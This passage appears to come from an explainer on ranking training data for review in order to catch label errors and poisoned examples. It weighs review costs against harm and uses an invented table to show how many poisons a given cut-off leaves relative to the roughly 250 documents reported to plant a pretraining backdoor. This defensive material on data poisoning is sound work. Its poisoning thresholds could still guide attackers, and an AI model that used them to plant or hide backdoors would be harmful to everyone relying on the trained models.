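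The automatic cut-off probably misses most of the errors in ImageNet's validation labels, about 12% of which Volkov and colleagues found to be wrong. This is partly because the ranking is weak, with an AUC of only 0.68 on ImageNet labels that people had already checked. Removing the flagged images from the training data changed the F1 of simple classifiers by less than one percentage point on all five datasets tested.

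SelfClean can instead give a reviewer the ranked list and let them decide where to stop. Gröger and colleagues estimate that this typically reduces the number of inspections by a factor of 5 to 50, depending on the type of problem and the method of comparison. They advise against automatically deleting every flagged image, since an odd one may show a rare disease.

When poison is rare, it is risky to end the review as soon as the reviewer stops finding it. If the reviewer checks 300 random examples from the next 10,000 in the ranking and all are clean, up to 1% of the 10,000, or 100 examples, could still be poisoned.

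### Counting the costs

Another way to choose a cut-off is to compare the harm of leaving an example in with the effort of reviewing it. Let q be the probability that an example is poisoned, H the harm done by one missed poison, and r the effort of one review, measured in the same units as H. If reviewers always recognise poison, a review is worthwhile when qH > r.

Suppose a review costs $0.50 and a missed poisoned example does $1,000 of harm. Reviewing an example is then worthwhile if q, the probability that it is poisoned, is above 0.05%. If 250 of a million examples are poisoned, that probability is 0.025% for a random example, so reviewing the whole corpus would cost more than it saved. If a ranking puts all 250 poisoned examples in the top 10,000, the average probability there is 2.5%, and each review prevents $25 of harm on average.

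Deleting an example without reviewing it costs (1 − q)v on average, so deletion is cheaper than review when (1 − q)v < r. One web page among millions is probably worth less than a minute of a reviewer's time, but a medical scan with a confirmed diagnosis may be worth far more.

This calculation assumes that each missed poison does the same harm, which is wrong for many backdoors. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor and 100 did not. If 100 is also the safe maximum here, the harm depends on whether more than 100 poisoned examples remain after review. The table uses an invented ranking and assumes one minute per review.

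| Examples flagged | Recall | Left of 250 poisons | Left of 1,000 poisons | Hours to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 150 | 600 | 17 |
| 5,000 | 70% | 75 | 300 | 83 |
| 20,000 | 90% | 25 | 100 | 333 |
| 100,000 | 98% | 5 | 20 | 1,667 |

Flagging 1,000 examples catches 100 of the 250 poisoned ones, but the remaining 150 are enough for the backdoor to work. Flagging 5,000 stops the backdoor, and flagging more has no added benefit. If the attacker had inserted 1,000 poisoned examples, the user would have to flag 20,000. The right cut-off depends on how many poisoned examples the attacker could have inserted and how many the backdoor needs to work, and the user can only guess at both.

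Users can treat parts of the ranking differently. For example, they might have people review the top 1,000 examples, delete the next 9,000 without review and give the next 90,000 less weight in training. This takes 17 hours of review and deletes less than 1% of the data. Lower weights keep some of the value of rare clean examples, but they may not stop a backdoor. It's possible that 250 poisoned examples at 40% weight act like 100 at full weight, but this would need testing on the specific model.

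Review also helps find unflagged poisoned examples when they resemble the flagged ones. Once a reviewer confirms one poisoned example, searching the whole corpus for its nearest neighbours can find the others, including those that ranked as normal because they were close together. The first cut-off then only has to flag one example from the group that a reviewer can recognise as poisoned.
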